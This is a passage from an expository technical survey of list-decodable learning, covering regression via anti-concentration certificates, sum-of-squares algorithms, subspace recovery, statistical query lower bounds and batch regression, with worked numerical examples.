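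For fixed α and ε, all of this is polynomial in d, and Chen and colleagues say that an error of 0.01 is achievable in "fully-polynomial time" when α is a constant. But in one of their illustrations, with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, the lower-bound construction already forces a list of more than 10²⁶⁰ candidates in 5,000 dimensions, which no algorithm could write down. Larger errors are easier to achieve, but still impractical for this algorithm. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the filter needs polynomials of degree over 4,000, and the second term, ignoring its constants, has about 700 million digits.

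The lower bound on the list length does not rule out a far faster method at that accuracy, since a computer can store a list of a billion candidates. A long list is mostly useful to someone who has another way to choose from it, such as using a few trusted data points.

### Which inliers the theorem covers

The theorem applies to Gaussians with identity covariance, or with any known covariance, since the learner can rescale the data first. Bounded covariance is not enough for such a result, as the section on short lists showed, and neither are thin tails. Suppose the whole sample follows N(0, I) and α = 0.1. The inliers could be the 10% of points farthest out in any direction. Each such subset satisfies the Poincaré condition from the last section with σ = 1, and its mean is 1.75 from the origin in that direction. The list therefore has to cover a sphere of radius 1.75. In 100 dimensions,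 covering it to within 0.5 takes more than 10⁵⁰ candidates, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension. A learner that knows the inliers are Gaussian can reject all of these subsets, because a Gaussian isn't cut off at a flat boundary.

The theorem doesn't cover Gaussians with unknown covariance, which are a more realistic target. *Finding Gaussian Structure in Bosonic States* (2026), a paper on learning quantum states, needs a list of candidate means and covariances for data that even the best Gaussian fits poorly. It still relies on a guarantee Ivkov and Kothari published in 2022, which suggests no high-accuracy replacement was available by October 2026.

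## Anti-concentration: linear regression and subspace recovery

So far the unknown quantity has been a mean, and every inlier has been a rough estimate of it. In linear regression, one data point tells the learner much less. Each point is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of d measurements and y is a number to predict from them, such as a patient's blood pressure from d test results. A fraction α of the n pairs are inliers, which follow

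y = ⟨w, x⟩ + noise.

The regressor w is a vector of d unknown coefficients, and the noise has scale σ. The adversary chooses both x and y in all the other pairs. The learner must return a short list of regressors, one of which is close to w. We can fix the units so that w has length at most 1, so an error of 1 is no better than guessing zero for every coefficient.

Even without noise, each inlier gives only one equation, and determining w takes d equations. With α = 0.1 and d = 100, the chance that 100 randomly chosen points are all inliers is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

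### Why bounded moments are not enough

A bound on the inliers' moments is enough to guarantee a short list when estimating a mean, but not in linear regression, even with no noise and unlimited data. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gives a counterexample.

Suppose each x is drawn uniformly from {0,1}^d and each y is a fair coin toss, independent of x. In half of the data, y equals the first bit, x₁. Because the toss is fair and independent of x, x is still uniform among these points, and y = x₁ holds exactly, so they could be the inliers, with α = 1/2. The points with y = x₂ could be the inliers too, and so on for all d coordinates. So d regressors fit the data equally well, each with one coefficient of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

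In 10,000 dimensions, a list of 100 candidates has to cover 10,000 such regressors, so some candidate is the closest to at least 100 of them. The best choice for that candidate is their average, which is at least 0.995 from each. A list containing only the zero vector has an error of 1.

The moments of x are not to blame. After rescaling the bits to ±1, this is the same distribution whose fourth moment had a one-line sum-of-squares proof. The outliers aren't strange either, since the points with y ≠ x₁ follow the rule y = 1 − x₁. Karmalkar and colleagues conclude that even separating a plain mixture of two linear rules is impossible when x is uniform on {0,1}^d. For smaller α, the adversary needs coordinates with more levels. If each coordinate takes ten equally likely values and y is an independent draw from the same ten, each formula y = xᵢ holds for a tenth of the data. (The printed lemma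 for bits uses a label that is not a fair coin, but the lemma for several levels, applied to two, gives the example above.)

### How anti-concentration limits the list

Two regressors w and w′ predict the same y for a point x exactly when ⟨x, w − w′⟩ = 0. In the example, the formulas y = x₁ and y = x₂ agree whenever the first two bits are equal, which is half the time. Anti-concentration rules out this kind of overlap. In its simplest form, it requires that for every nonzero direction v, the probability that ⟨x, v⟩ = 0 is less than some small δ. With noisy data, the condition has to cover a narrow interval instead of a single value, so it requires that

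|⟨x, v⟩| ≤ δ with probability at most Cδ,

for every v of length 1 and some constant C. For N(0, I), the position along any line follows a bell curve with density below 0.4, so C = 0.8 works. Moment bounds limit how many inliers lie far from the middle, whereas anti-concentration limits how many lie very close to it.

A counting argument like the one for means now gives a short list. Suppose the inliers' x-values follow N(0, I) and the noise never exceeds σ. Call a regressor plausible if it fits, to within σ, some group of αn points whose x-values are as anti-concentrated as a Gaussian's.

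1. If two plausible regressors are a distance D apart, their predictions differ by at most 2σ on any point that fits both. Along the line through the two regressors, such a point lies within 2σ/D of zero.
2. By anti-concentration, at most a fraction 1.6σ/D of either group lies there. When D is at least 3.2σ/α, this fraction is at most α/2, so the groups share at most α²n/2 points.
3. As with means, such small overlaps limit the number of groups. Groups for 2/α regressors, all this far apart, would contain more than n different points, which is impossible.

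So a list of fewer than 2/α regressors contains one within 3.2σ/α of w. At α = 0.1, that means at most 19 candidates and an error of at most 32σ. These bounds hold in any dimension, and the error is zero when there is no noise.

Karmalkar and colleagues show that the requirement is sharp in the noise-free case. If every hyperplane through the origin contains less than an α fraction of the inliers, there is a short list that contains w itself. The uniform distribution on {0,1}^d narrowly misses this condition at α = 1/2, because some of these hyperplanes contain exactly half of its points, and no list with fewer than d entries is then guaranteed to contain w.

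### Spreading the weight over the data

An algorithm can't check every group of αn points. If it instead listed every regressor that fits αn points exactly, without checking the groups for anti-concentration, the list would be far too long. For example, with d = 100 and α = 0.1, the adversary can place all its x-values on the coordinate axes, one unit from the origin, and give half of the points on each axis the label 0.1 and the other half −0.1. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ regressors with coefficients ±0.1 fits half of the outliers.

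Karmalkar and colleagues instead consider probability distributions over groups, where each group has αn points and a single regressor that fits them all. The frequency fᵢ of a data point is the chance that a randomly drawn group contains it. Among all these distributions, they choose one that minimises Σfᵢ², which makes the frequencies as equal as possible. The groups then can't avoid the inliers, for reasons that Raghavendra and Yau (2019), in *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares*, set out in a short proof:

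1. The inliers are themselves an allowed group. Moving a little probability onto that group cannot reduce Σfᵢ², which is already at its minimum. This implies that the inliers' frequencies add up to at least Σfᵢ².
2. All the frequencies together add up to αn, so Σfᵢ² is at least α²n, the value it would have if every point had frequency α.
3. A random group therefore contains at least α²n inliers on average.

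With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, each group has 100 points, and on average at least 10 of them are inliers. Suppose no wrong regressor fits more than 5 of the 100 inliers. Then any group with more than 5 inliers must have w as its regressor. At least 5% of the groups have more than 5 inliers, since otherwise the average would be below 10. If we draw 90 groups and list their regressors, the list contains w with probability above 99%.

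### From distributions over groups to a convex program

Finding such a distribution is intractable, so both papers relax the problem using sums of squares. The program has a switch sᵢ for each data point and a vector u for the regressor, with the constraints

Σsᵢ = αn, sᵢ² = sᵢ, sᵢ(yᵢ − ⟨u, xᵢ⟩) = 0, ‖u‖² ≤ 1.

The second constraint makes each switch 0 or 1, and the third requires u to fit every point whose switch is on. The algorithm chooses a pseudo-expectation Ẽ that minimises the sum of the squares of Ẽ[sᵢ] subject to these constraints. The three-step proof above uses only the averages of the switches, so it still holds.

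The difficulty is that a pseudo-expectation supplies averages but no groups to draw from. Karmalkar and colleagues solve this with "rounding by votes". Each data point gets the vote

vᵢ = Ẽ[sᵢu] / Ẽ[sᵢ],

which corresponds to the average regressor among the groups containing that point. The algorithm draws a number of points proportional to 1/α, with probabilities proportional to Ẽ[sᵢ], and lists their votes.

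To see why this works, suppose Ẽ is an average over real groups. Groups with many inliers have w as their regressor, while those with few may have a wrong regressor but influence few of the inliers' votes. Most inliers, weighted by Ẽ[sᵢ], therefore have votes close to w. Each draw picks an inlier with probability at least α, and with probability at least α/2 it picks one whose vote is within the target error η of w.

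For a pseudo-expectation, this argument needs a sum-of-squares proof of anti-concentration. Moment bounds are already inequalities between polynomials, but "⟨x, v⟩ = 0" is an event, so a polynomial has to replace it. Karmalkar and colleagues use a polynomial p in one variable with p(0) = 1 for which p(⟨x, v⟩)² has a small average over the inliers. This square equals 1 for every inlier with ⟨x, v⟩ = 0 and is never negative, so its average is at least the fraction of such inliers.

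For a Gaussian, the best quadratic is p(z) = 1 − z²/3, and the average of its square is 2/3. With this polynomial, we can prove only that no wrong regressor fits more than two thirds of the inliers. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes degree 156, and to a hundredth about 15,700, because the best possible bound falls only as 1/√t with the degree t. The algorithm needs a bound of order α²η², so t must be of order 1/(α⁴η⁴). This is the main reason regression takes so much more computation than mean estimation.

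### What the two regression algorithms achieve

The algorithm of Karmalkar and colleagues returns a list of length proportional to 1/α with an error of order σ/α + η, for any chosen η. The guarantee is useful only if σ is well below α. For Gaussian x, the algorithm needs (d/αη)^O(1/α⁴η⁴) samples and runs in time (d/αη)^O(1/α⁸η⁸). Both are polynomial in d for fixed α and η, but at α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 the exponent in the sample size is 160,000, ignoring the constant in the O(·).

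Raghavendra and Yau independently found a similar result. They use the same switches and the same way of spreading the weight, and add constraints that force the chosen points to have nearly Gaussian moments. They round by conditioning on one data point at a time. The algorithm picks a point, sets its switch to 1 with probability Ẽ[sᵢ] and to 0 otherwise, and updates all the other averages to match. If the averages are a blend of ten regressors, turning on one point's switch eliminates the regressors that don't fit that point. After about 1/α⁴ steps, the remaining regressors nearly agree, and the algorithm outputs their average.

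A single run ends near w with probability of order α, so about 1/α runs produce a list in which the best candidate has at most half the initial error. The algorithm then subtracts each candidate's predictions from the y-values and repeats the process on the residuals, until the error is of order σ/α^(3/2).

Every halving multiplies the length of the list by about 1/α. Raghavendra and Yau give an example with α = 1/4, a regressor of length 1 and σ = 10⁻⁷, and call the list constant-sized, in the sense that its length doesn't grow with d. Reaching the final error in this example takes about 20 halvings, so the list has about 4²⁰ entries, or about a trillion. The voting method of Karmalkar and colleagues gives a much shorter list, but its running time grows very quickly as η shrinks.

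Both algorithms also apply to mixtures of linear rules. Karmalkar and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier methods for mixtures, theirs doesn't require the rules to be far apart.

Anti-concentration is harder to certify than moment bounds. The 2019 papers cover Gaussians and other light-tailed distributions with the same shape in every direction, as well as moderately stretched versions of them. Karmalkar and colleagues also handle the uniform distribution on {0,1}^d, but only for regressors whose coefficients all have the same magnitude. Two such regressors can be far apart only if they differ in many coordinates. In 400 dimensions, for instance, two regressors of length 1 that are a distance of 1 apart differ in 100 coordinates and agree on at most 8% of the points.

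The large exponents are not just a weakness of the proofs. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) notes that later work showed that an exponential dependence on 1/α is necessary for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages.

### Subspace recovery

Without noise, the inliers in a regression problem all lie on one hyperplane in d + 1 dimensions, the set of points (x, y) with y = ⟨w, x⟩. Subspace recovery generalises this to an unknown r-dimensional subspace V of d-dimensional space. The inliers lie in V, with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction within V, and the other points can be anywhere. The learner must return a short list of subspaces, one of which is close to V.

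An efficient method needs some assumption about how the inliers are spread within V. Hardt and Moitra's 2013 algorithm assumes only that the points are in general position, but it needs α to be at least r/d. For a hyperplane in 100 dimensions, that means at least 99% inliers. Raghavendra and Yau point out in *List Decodable Subspace Recovery* (2020) that handling α below r/d without further assumptions is computationally hard if the small-set expansion hypothesis holds.

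The projection matrix Π of V sends every point to the nearest point of V. The error of a candidate Π̂ is usually measured by the Frobenius norm of Π̂ − Π, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For two lines at an angle θ, this norm is √2 · sin θ. For two r-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other, it is √(2r), the largest possible value, or about 141 when r = 10,000.

Raghavendra and Yau gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. Their bound on the squared error is proportional to r, so the error can grow as √r. The worst possible error also grows as √r, so the bound allows a fixed share of the subspace to be wrong however large r is. The first version of Bakshi and Kothari's *List-Decodable Subspace Recovery* (2020) had an error that grew only logarithmically with r, but its algorithm took more than polynomial time. Both results required certified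 anti-concentration. A January 2021 revision of the paper removed the error's dependence on dimension, made the running time polynomial and dropped the anti-concentration requirement.

### How the dimension drops out

The main idea is to look at quadratic functions of the data instead of positions along a line. Suppose another r-dimensional subspace V′ contains an α fraction of the inliers, and let D be the Frobenius distance between the two projection matrices. The squared distance from an inlier to V′ is a quadratic function of the inlier, and it is zero for every inlier in V′. Its average over all the inliers is D²/2. For Gaussian inliers, its standard deviation is at most D. By Chebyshev's inequality, the fraction of inliers for which it is zero is at most

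D² / (D²/2)² = 4/D².

This fraction is at least α, so D is at most 2/√α. At α = 0.1, the bound is 6.3 whether r is 100 or 10,000.

The argument uses only the variance of quadratic functions, so it also works for random ±1 coordinates, where anti-concentration fails. The subspace defined by x₁ = x₂ contains half of those points, and each further equation, such as x₃ = x₄, halves the share. A subspace defined by three such equations contains an eighth of the inliers and can be wrong in three directions, an error of √6 ≈ 2.4. Perfect recovery is therefore impossible, but a subspace that is wrong in hundreds of directions would contain almost no inliers.

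To turn this into an algorithm, Bakshi and Kothari assume certifiable hypercontractivity, which means that a sum-of-squares proof bounds the higher moments of every quadratic function of the inliers in terms of its variance. They also assume a bound on that variance. Gaussians, random bits and all distributions with independent, thin-tailed coordinates satisfy these assumptions. The program has the same switches as for regression, but the unknown is now a projection matrix, and each point whose switch is on must lie in its subspace. The spreading and the votes work as before. The list length and the error are both of order 1/α. This error is somewhat worse than 1/√α because the rounding step in the proof loses some accuracy.

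This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for regression. The error for a hyperplane can never exceed √2, so a bound of order 1/α is trivial. Bakshi and Kothari say that their guarantee is meaningful when r and d − r are much larger than 1/α, but both need to be much larger than 1/α², because the largest possible error grows only as the square root of the smaller of the two.

The exponents in the running time no longer depend on α, but they are still very large. The theorem requires (d log d/α)¹⁶ points and a running time of order n¹⁸ for n points, so the running time grows with d as d²⁸⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors.

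### Reaching a small error

For Gaussian inliers, zero error is possible in principle, because a wrong subspace contains almost none of them. The sum-of-squares version of this argument needs an initial rough bound on the error. The first version of Bakshi and Kothari's paper used the trivial bound √(2d), which is why its guarantee depended on the dimension. The revised version starts from the bound of order 1/α instead.

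The next step is to reduce the error without using polynomials of ever higher degree. Anti-concentration gives an inequality that allows a wrong subspace only if the group contains less than an α/2 share of the inliers. Bakshi and Kothari raise both sides of this inequality to a power m. Spreading the weight ensures that the m-th power of the inlier share averages at least αᵐ, while the allowance for error shrinks to (α/2)ᵐ, so the ratio of the allowance to αᵐ falls as 2⁻ᵐ. As a result, m has to grow only with log(1/η), whereas the degree in the earlier approach grew as a power of 1/η.

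To use this inequality, the algorithm takes votes from sets of m points instead of single points. All m points must be inliers, which may happen with probability about αᵐ, so the list needs about 1/αᵐ entries. As in high-accuracy mean estimation, improving the best candidate on the list makes the list longer. The same technique works for noise-free regression.

*List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) gives a stronger result for subspace recovery. Its algorithm's list length doesn't depend on η, and the running time grows only as a power of log(1/η), so it can reach an error of 2⁻ᵈ in time polynomial in d. But the list length and the exponent of n both grow quickly as α falls. At α = 0.1, the exponent is of order 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

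The table omits constant factors. In the rows for regression, w has length 1, and t is the degree of the anti-concentration certificate.

| Problem and method | Assumption about the inliers | List length | Order of error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, Karmalkar and colleagues | Gaussian x | 1/α | σ/α + η | (d/αη)^O(1/α⁸η⁸) |
| Regression, Raghavendra and Yau (2019) | Gaussian x | (1/σ)^O(log(1/α)) | σ/α^(3/2) | (1/σ)^O(log(1/α)) · d^O(1/α⁸) |
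| Regression, Bakshi and Kothari | certified anti-concentration, no noise | (1/α)^O(log t + log(1/η)) | η | n^O(t + log(1/η)) |
| Subspaces, Raghavendra and Yau (2020) | certified anti-concentration | 1/α | √r/α^(5/2) | polynomial in d for fixed α |
| Subspaces, Bakshi and Kothari | certified hypercontractivity | 1/α | 1/α | n¹⁸ |
| Subspaces, Bakshi and Kothari | Gaussian | (1/α)^O(log(1/α) + log(1/η)) | η | n^O(log(1/αη)/α⁴) |

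### Work since 2024

The 2024 theorem on subgaussian distributions showed that all of them have certificates for their moment bounds. No result that general can hold for anti-concentration, because random bits are subgaussian but not anti-concentrated. It remains open which anti-concentrated distributions have certificates that an algorithm can find.

*Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends the known cases to distributions that look different in different directions. These include anti-concentrated distributions with independent, bounded coordinates and uniform distributions on L_p balls, which range from diamonds through round balls to cubes. Verifying the certificates takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than any fixed power of d. The paper uses them for list-decodable regression in which w fits the inliers exactly. This result now covers measurements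 spread evenly over a range, but still excludes measurements that take only two values.

Other work aims to reduce the computation required. *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (2025) uses sketching, which compresses a large dataset into a smaller number of combinations of its points. It builds these combinations from expander graphs, which are networks that are well connected despite having few links.

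## Computational lower bounds, and how data grouped by source avoids them

The regression algorithms in the last section need on the order of d^(1/α⁴) samples. With d = 100 and α = 0.1, that is 100^10,000, ignoring constants. With unlimited computing time, far fewer will do. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* proves that on the order of d/α³ samples, or 100,000 in the same example, are then enough for a list of order 1/α candidates, the best of which has an error of order (σ/α)√log(1/α). That error is close to the best possible, because a list of length polynomial in 1/α can't guarantee an error below about (σ/α)/√log(1/α), however much data the learner has.

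The data may therefore determine a short list that a computer cannot find in reasonable time. Researchers cannot prove with current methods that no fast algorithm exists, so they instead prove that large families of algorithms must fail. For list-decodable learning, they have mostly studied algorithms that access the data only through averages.

### Statistical queries

In the statistical query model, the learner queries an oracle instead of seeing data points. For each query, the learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function q that assigns each possible point a number between −1 and 1. The oracle may reply with any number within τ of the average of q over the data distribution, including the least helpful one.

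For example, q could be 1 for points whose first coordinate is above 5 and 0 for all others. If the true fraction of such points is 0.134 and the tolerance is 0.01, the oracle may return anything from 0.124 to 0.144. A learner with N real samples could instead estimate this fraction by averaging q over them, with an error of order 1/√N. A tolerance of τ therefore corresponds to about 1/τ² samples, or 10,000 here. This is why researchers treat a proof that an algorithm needs very small tolerances as evidence that it needs very many samples.

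The model covers several kinds of algorithm. A variance is an average of squares, so a filter that looks for directions of large variance can work entirely with queries. Methods based on higher moments can too, as can local search methods that improve a guess step by step. The multifilters described earlier also fit the model, since they need only averages and the fractions of points on either side of a cut.

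### Building a sample that hides its inliers

To prove a lower bound for Gaussian means, Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a sample that has the same low-order moments as N(0, I), even though an α fraction of it comes from N(μ, I) with μ far from the origin. The lower bounds on the error of short lists already used distributions that match the first t moments. Here the adversary builds such a distribution and hides it in three steps.

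1. **Start on a line.** The adversary takes an α share of a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean m. With α = 0.01 and m = 2, this cluster adds 0.02 to the mean of the whole distribution and 0.04 to its average square, compared with N(0, 1).
2. **Correct the moments.** The remaining 1 − α starts out as N(0, 1). Between −1 and 1, the adversary adds a polynomial of degree t to the density, chosen to cancel the cluster's effect on the first t moments. For t = 2 in this example, the polynomial is 0.075 − 0.03x − 0.225x². It moves density from the ends of the interval towards the middle, and slightly to the left. The total mass is still 1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1.
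3. **Hide the line.** The adversary picks a random direction v in d dimensions. Positions along v follow the distribution just built, and positions in all perpendicular directions follow an independent standard Gaussian.

The result is a valid corrupted sample, because an α fraction of it comes from N(mv, I). As before, m can be of order α^(−1/t) for a fixed t, but not much larger, because the correcting polynomial would then make the density negative somewhere. A learner that can't find v has an error of order α^(−1/t).

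Any polynomial of degree at most t in the d coordinates has the same average under this distribution as under N(0, I), whatever v is. This is because averaging over the directions perpendicular to v leaves a polynomial of degree at most t in the position along v, where the moments up to degree t match those of N(0, 1). The mean, the covariance matrix and all other moments up to degree t are therefore identical to those of N(0, I), so an algorithm that uses only these averages learns nothing about v.

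### Why other queries don't help much

A query doesn't have to be a polynomial. A learner that happened to guess v could ask what fraction of the points lie near m along v. But there are too many directions to try, and a query that is informative about one direction is almost useless for the others.

To see why, define the effect of v on a query as the difference between the query's average on the sample with hidden direction v and its average on N(0, I). Let u and v be two possible hidden directions, both unit vectors, with inner product s. Since the first t moments match, only terms of degree t + 1 or more contribute to an effect. The degree-j terms for u and v overlap in proportion to sʲ, so the overlap between the two effects is at most |s|^(t+1), times a factor that doesn't depend on d. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.01, so with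 t = 6 the overlap is of order 10⁻¹⁴.

No bounded function can correlate strongly with many nearly unrelated effects. If all the overlaps are at most γ, a query with a tolerance somewhat above √γ can detect only about 1/γ directions. For every other direction, the oracle can reply with the average for N(0, I), so the learner can rule out only the few directions the query would have detected. The number of nearly perpendicular directions is exponential in a power of d, so the learner needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance near √γ. If every pair of directions overlapped as little as in the example, the tolerance would have to be about 10⁻⁷, which would require about 10¹⁴ samples. Exponentially many directions can't all be that close to perpendicular, so the theorem has a somewhat smaller exponent.

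### The bound for Gaussian means

Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that a statistical query algorithm whose best candidate is within a small constant times α^(−1/t) of the mean must do at least one of three things: return a list exponentially long in a power of d, make exponentially many queries, or use a query with tolerance at most

exp(O(α^(−2/t))) · d^(−Ω(t)),

where Ω(t) means at least a constant times t. (The formal version of the theorem prints the exponent of d without its minus sign.) Reaching such a tolerance by averaging takes d^Ω(t) samples when d is large.

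The polynomial multifilter reaches about this error with d^O(t) samples, so the two results agree up to the constant in the exponent. They also explain why no earlier algorithm combined an error near √log(1/α) with fully polynomial running time. For any fixed t, α^(−1/t) is larger than every power of log(1/α) once α is small enough, so an algorithm whose error is only a power of log(1/α) must use an exponent of d that grows as α falls. At that accuracy, the multifilter's exponent is of order log(1/α).

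The factor exp(O(α^(−2/t))) weakens the bound when inliers are very rare. For t = 4, ignoring the constant in the exponent, it is e¹⁰ at α = 0.01 but e¹⁰⁰ at α = 0.0001. In the second case, d would have to be extremely large for the theorem to rule anything out. The theorem therefore describes how the required computation grows with dimension for a fixed α, and is a poor guide to how much computation a particular dataset requires.

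### The bound for regression

The same construction doesn't work directly for regression, because the labels y can't be made to look like one more Gaussian coordinate. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* instead hides the regressor separately for each value of y.

Suppose x follows N(0, I), the regressor is w = ρv with v of length 1, and y is scaled to have variance 1, so the noise variance is σ² = 1 − ρ². Among inliers with a given label y, positions along v follow a Gaussian with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ², and positions in every perpendicular direction are standard Gaussian. When there is little noise, the distribution along v is a narrow spike near y. The adversary has to add outliers with the same label so that the inliers and outliers together have the same low moments along v as N(0, 1).

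The adversary can hide a surprisingly large spike. A distribution that takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each has the same first five moments as N(0, 1). This is also why the best quadratic certificate of anti-concentration in the last section could only prove a bound of two thirds. Reducing that bound to a tenth took a polynomial of degree 156, and a distribution can correspondingly put a tenth of its mass exactly at 0 and still match the first 300 moments of N(0, 1). The polynomials that make regression slow also limit the size of the spike the adversary can hide. The paper makes this precise with linear programming duality, which shows that suitable outliers exist without constructing them.

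Inliers with large labels are harder to hide, because their spike lies far out in the tail of N(0, 1), where little mass fits. The adversary gets around this by spreading the labels in the whole sample much more widely, with variance 1/α. At α = 0.01, the labels have a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for the inliers. Inliers are still 1% of the whole sample, but they make up 10% of the points with labels near 0, about 1.4% near y = 2 and about 0.1% near y = 3.

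The proof guarantees that on the order of 1/√α moments match. When w has length at most 1 and σ is at most α, any statistical query algorithm that estimates w to within 1/4 must therefore return an exponentially long list, make exponentially many queries, or use a tolerance of at most d^(−Ω(1/√α))/σ. The table compares the two problems, leaving out factors that depend on the noise. Its last column gives the number of samples needed to answer the most precise query by averaging.

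| Problem | Enough with unlimited computing | Used by a known algorithm | Implied by the query bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, error of order α^(−1/t) | d/α³ | d^O(t)/poly(α) | d^Ω(t) |
| Regression, error 1/4 | d/α³ | (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) | d^Ω(1/√α) |

The upper and lower bounds on running time match much less closely for regression than for means. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* describes the match as qualitative, since the exponent of d is a power of 1/α in both bounds. But at α = 0.1, the exponent is of order 3 in the lower bound and of order 10,000 for the 2019 algorithms. The lower bound rules out a running time in which the power of d doesn't depend on α, but it allows algorithms enormously faster than those of 2019.

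The lower bound also separates list-decodable regression from the easier problem of learning a mixture of linear regressions. Suppose the data consist of k equal groups, each following its own linear rule, and the rules are well separated. Running a list-decoding algorithm with α = 1/k would recover all of them, but by the lower bound the exponent of d in its complexity would have to grow as a power of k. An algorithm designed for such mixtures, which can also be written with statistical queries, has complexity that grows only quasi-polynomially in k. It does much better because it uses the structure of all the groups, whereas list decoding treats the other groups as adversarial noise.

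### What the bounds leave open

A statistical query lower bound applies only to statistical query algorithms, and other algorithms can sometimes do better. The standard example is learning a parity, which is whether the number of ones in an unknown set of positions in a bit string is odd or even. This takes exponential effort with statistical queries, but a learner with access to individual examples can solve a system of linear equations by Gaussian elimination. Lattice basis reduction, a method for finding short whole-number combinations of vectors, also solves some hidden-direction problems more efficiently than the bounds allow for statistical query algorithms.

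Both methods need almost exact data, so they have no obvious use against the hard instance for Gaussian means, where the hidden cluster is as spread out as any other Gaussian. It is less clear whether they could help with regression when there is very little noise. The tolerance permitted in the regression lower bound is divided by σ, so the bound weakens as the noise shrinks and gives no information about the noise-free case.

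The sum-of-squares programs in earlier sections have constraints for individual data points, so they aren't literally statistical query algorithms. Two other kinds of lower bound come closer to covering them.

Low-degree bounds apply to tests that compute a polynomial in the coordinates of the whole sample and compare the result with a threshold. One term of such a polynomial can multiply values from several data points, so a test can use the average inner product between pairs of points, which no single statistical query can compute. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* uses a known link between statistical queries and low-degree tests to show that these tests also fail on its hard instance, unless the number of samples is about as large as the query bound implies. This holds even if each term combines a number of points that grows as a small power of d.

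These tests decide whether the sample hides a regressor or has labels unrelated to x, so the paper also shows that a list-decoding algorithm could decide this. The learner runs the algorithm on half of the data, applies a random rotation to every x in the other half, runs the algorithm again and rotates the second list back. If there is a real regressor, both lists contain a candidate close to it, so the lists have a near match. If there isn't, the candidates in the second list point in random directions after the learner rotates them back, and in high dimensions a near match is extremely unlikely. List-decodable regression is therefore at least as hard as the testing problem.

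A lower bound for sum-of-squares programs requires a different proof. One has to take data with no hidden direction and construct a pseudo-expectation that satisfies every constraint the program would impose if the data had one. The program then can't distinguish the two cases. Neither of the two papers proves such a bound, but researchers have since done so for hidden-direction problems. These bounds are the most relevant evidence for this field because so many of its algorithms are sum-of-squares programs.

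These results also all assume outliers designed around a secret direction, so they don't imply that a dataset full of careless ratings or broken sensor readings is hard to learn from.

### A subspace with too few inliers

For subspace recovery, Hardt and Moitra proved in 2013 that finding an r-dimensional subspace is hard when α is below r/d, assuming the small-set expansion hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about graphs. Their result covers every polynomial-time algorithm, including those that look at individual points.

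A network of 1,000 people, each with the same number of friends, shows the link to graphs. Each person gets an axis in 1,000-dimensional space, and each friendship becomes a data point that is a random combination of the two friends' axes. Suppose a group of 100 people has 90% of its friendships within the group. These internal friendships are 9% of all friendships in the network, and their data points all lie in the 100-dimensional subspace spanned by the group's axes, so r/d is 10% and α is 9%. An algorithm that could find the subspace at this α would also find the group. According to the hypothesis, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish a network that contains such a close-knit small group from one in which every small group has nearly all its friendships with outsiders.

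Each inlier in this example has only two nonzero coordinates, so the inliers are very unevenly spread within their subspace. The assumptions behind the algorithms in the last section exclude such inliers.

### Samples that arrive in batches

In many applications, the data come grouped by source. A film recommendation service receives several ratings from each user, and a sensor network receives several readings from each sensor. If each source is reliable or unreliable as a whole, the learner knows that either all of the samples from a source can be trusted or none of them can, even though it doesn't know which sources are reliable.

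In *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, each source supplies a batch of b pairs (x, y). With probability α, the whole batch consists of independent genuine samples that follow y = ⟨w, x⟩ + noise. Otherwise the batch can be anything. With b = 1, this is the regression problem from the last section. If b is at least of order d, one genuine batch contains enough equations to determine w approximately, so the learner can solve each batch separately. But sources rarely supply that many samples (few users rate thousands of films, for example), so the useful batch sizes are between 1 and d.

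Grouping helps because samples from the same source can be averaged safely. If the coordinates of x are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, the product yx has mean w, so every genuine pair (x, y) gives a rough estimate of the regressor w. This turns regression into mean estimation, but estimates from single samples are too noisy to be useful. Suppose w has length 1, the noise is negligible and α = 0.1. For Gaussian x, the variance of yx is between 1 and 2 in every direction, so a variance-based algorithm for list-decodable mean estimation has an error of about 1/√α ≈ 3.2. Guessing zero for every coefficient gives an error of only 1.

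Averaging yx over a genuine batch of 40 points divides the variance by 40, so the error falls to about 3.2/√40 ≈ 0.5. The learner has now halved the error. Without batches, it could still average 40 points at a time, but the chance that 40 randomly chosen points are all genuine is 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with one in ten for a randomly chosen batch.

A batch also lets the learner compare two candidate regressors reliably. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and a wrong candidate is at distance 1 from the true regressor w. On a single genuine point with Gaussian x, the two regressors' predictions differ by less than 0.1 about 8% of the time, and such a point hardly distinguishes them. On a genuine batch of 20 points, the wrong candidate's squared errors add up to about 20, compared with about 0.2 for w, so the wrong candidate almost never fits better. A learner with only single points needs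 anti-concentration to limit accidental agreement, but a much weaker condition is enough for batches, because the wrong candidate only has to predict badly on a reasonable share of the points in a batch.

### Batches of about 1/α samples

Das, Jain, Kong and Sen proposed the batch version of the problem in 2023 in response to the lower bound for single samples. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* reports that their algorithm needs batches of about 1/α samples, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and uses a number of batches polynomial in d, b and 1/α, so the exponent of d no longer depends on α. It returns a list of order 1/α² candidates, the best of which has an error of about σ/√(αb).

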